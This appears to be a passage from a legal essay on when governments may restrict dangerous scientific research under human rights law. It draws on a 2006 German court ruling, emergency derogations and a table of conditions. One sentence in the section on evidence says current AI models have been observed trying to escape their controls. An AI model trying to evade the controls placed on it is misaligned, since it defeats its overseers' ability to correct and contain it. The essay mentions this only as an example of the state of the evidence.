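At the last step of the proportionality test, a court compares a restriction's benefits with its burdens. Suppose that banning an experiment would delay a vaccine, leading to 1,000 deaths, and that the experiment might kill all 8 billion people. The ban saves more expected lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 8 million. If the government also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of one in 10 trillion is enough. The government could then justify banning almost any research that someone could connect with extinction.

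*The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the usual reply that the danger is not tiny. It reports that some observers consider a terrible outcome nearly inevitable unless biologists change how they conduct and publish research. If those observers are right, governments have a strong case for rules that cover the whole field, but not necessarily for stopping a particular experiment.

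Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced the same problem in 2006. Some lower courts had reasoned that a terrorist attack could be so destructive that the mere possibility of one justified the search. The Constitutional Court accepted that the authorities need less certainty when more is at stake or when the measure is less intrusive. But it held that even for exceptionally important interests, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", and that a serious interference with rights needs a basis in specific facts.

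A court that followed this approach would look at the evidence before considering how many people might die. If a government had only speculation about how an experiment could end the world, the court would never weigh the 8 billion lives at stake. The ruling is German law and concerns the privacy of people with no known connection to any danger. A laboratory that makes a contagious virus is the source of the danger, so a court would probably demand less evidence before restricting it.

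Requiring evidence is harder when the decisive evidence would be the disaster itself. For some dangers, however, there is good evidence of the earlier steps that could lead to disaster. The German court allowed for a "permanent danger", in which damage might occur at any point over a long period, provided that specific facts make the damage sufficiently probable. Records of laboratory infections could provide such facts about a virus that spreads easily.

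Biologists can also test parts of the argument against creating mirror bacteria without creating any; for example, they can test whether immune cells recognize mirror-image molecules. The evidence about superintelligence is weaker. Developers can observe today's models trying to escape their controls, but they have to guess how a much more capable system would behave.

Some dangers may give no evidence in advance, and a government that waits for specific facts would act too late to prevent them. But if the possibility of harm were enough to justify a restriction, a government could ban almost anything. The best compromise is to let weak evidence justify only mild or temporary measures, preferably ones that produce better evidence. For example, a plausible but untested warning about a virus could justify a six-month pause in research on the intact virus while scientists studied harmless fragments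 of it, but not a permanent ban on the field.

Courts can still apply the requirement to use the mildest effective means fairly well, because they can often compare two precautions without knowing how many people a disaster would kill. Extreme stakes can also count against a ban. Suppose a national ban stops two-thirds of a dangerous line of work and drives the remaining third to countries where each experiment is four times as likely to cause a pandemic. The total risk rises by a third, and the case against the ban gets stronger the more people a pandemic could kill.

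The 2006 ruling also weakens the argument that only a ban eliminates the risk completely. The court held that the state may not pursue absolute security, which it could hardly achieve without abolishing freedom. A government therefore has to choose an aim that leaves some risk, and milder measures may be enough to achieve it.

The protected core of freedom of research would hold however many lives were at stake, but it probably covers very little. The best candidates are the freedom to think about a question and the freedom to dispute official claims about safety. Vöneky derives freedom of research partly from freedom of thought, which the ICCPR doesn't let states suspend even in an emergency. Making a virus would fall outside this core. Scientists could think freely about an idea that was dangerous in itself, as in Bostrom's story about Szilard, but it is much less certain that they could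 share it.

Time limits on a research ban can fail if nobody learns anything while the ban is in force. A government could renew a ban on mirror bacteria every three years and cite the same uncertainty each time. To prevent this, the law could allow renewal only if the government had tried to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding safe tests.

Independent review and appeals remain useful even when direct evidence is impossible to get. A reviewer can check whether officials considered milder measures, consulted people with no stake in the result and answered the best objections. The experiment should usually stay on hold during an appeal, because nobody can recall a virus once it escapes, and a scientist who wins can still run the experiment later. The delay is fair only if the court decides quickly.

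These safeguards limit how often a government reaches the final comparison, but they do not stop a very large number of lives from dominating it. If a government has good evidence of a danger to billions of people, and no milder measure would reduce the danger enough, the number of lives at stake should decide the outcome.

### Emergency powers

The ICCPR and the European Convention both let a state derogate from, or suspend, some rights in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The state has to notify the other members through an international official and may do only what the situation strictly requires. It may not suspend the ban on torture, but it may suspend freedom of expression, and with it much of the protection for publishing research.

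The ICESCR has no derogation clause, so a state cannot suspend its duty to respect freedom of research. Derogating from the ICCPR does not remove that duty either, because the ICCPR allows derogations only if they are consistent with the state's other obligations under international law. If a state has ratified both treaties, its emergency restrictions on research still have to meet the ICESCR's ordinary conditions.

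Derogation suits an outbreak much better than the continuing possibility of one, because the UN Human Rights Committee requires derogations to be exceptional and temporary. If a dangerous virus had just escaped, a government might need to close laboratories and withhold a genetic sequence for several weeks. But scientists may be able to make such a virus for as long as the knowledge exists.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted that the threat of terrorism after 2001 was an emergency, although it had lasted for years, and that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. A government worried about an engineered pandemic could cite both points. But the Court added that the length of an emergency may affect whether the response is proportionate, and it ruled against Britain for detaining foreign suspects without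 trial. Treating a permanent possibility of disaster as an emergency could also allow governments to keep emergency powers indefinitely.

The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that governments seldom need to derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights to protect public health. In 2020, ten of the 47 countries then in the Council of Europe notified it that they were doing so. Most of the others, including Germany, France and Italy, closed schools and businesses under the Convention's ordinary rules for limiting rights. Rules flexible enough to allow lockdowns would probably also allow a government to close a laboratory.

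### Conditions for a compatible restriction

In the table, "settled" means that treaty texts or consistent interpretations support the condition for states that have accepted the relevant treaty. "Contested" means that courts, governments or scholars disagree about the condition, or that only some legal systems recognize it. "Inference" means that the condition seems to follow from existing law but is not clearly established for research in international human rights law.

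| Condition | Status | Basis or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A published law authorizes the restriction, and scientists can foresee what it covers | Settled | Both covenants and the European Convention require a legal basis |
| The restriction serves a permitted aim, such as protecting life or health | Settled | Scholars disagree about whether national security is enough under the ICESCR |
| It would work, and no milder measure would achieve the aim | Settled | A government can still influence the result by how it defines the aim |
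| Its burdens do not outweigh its benefits | Settled | Nobody has settled how to count improbable deaths |
| It does not discriminate by ethnic origin | Settled | Both covenants forbid such discrimination |
| Scientists can challenge it before an independent body | Settled | States must provide an effective remedy, though not always a court |
| It leaves the core of the right intact | Settled | The contents of that core are unclear |
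| Specific evidence supports the danger, however large the possible harm | Contested | German judges require this for serious interferences, but there is no agreed international standard |
| The state justifies the restriction, and scientists supply evidence of safety | Contested | *Look before you leap* supports sharing the burden, but traditional human rights law places it on the state |
| The state meets the same test when it withdraws money for safety reasons | Contested | The UN committee has separate criteria for backward steps |
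| The state counts harm over about 70 years and not all possible future lives | Contested | Vöneky proposes this period, while the Maastricht Principles look much further ahead |
| Weak evidence supports only mild or temporary measures | Inference | The German ruling on police searches supports a sliding scale |
| A ban covers making a dangerous thing, not asking questions about it | Inference | The UN committee requires stricter justification for limits on content |
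| The restriction expires unless the government renews it and shows that it has tried to reduce the uncertainty | Inference | The UN committee's time limit on backward steps supports the first half |
| Officials monitor materials before people, and do not reuse private data for lesser purposes | Inference | It extends the mildest-means rule and German limits on surveillance to research |
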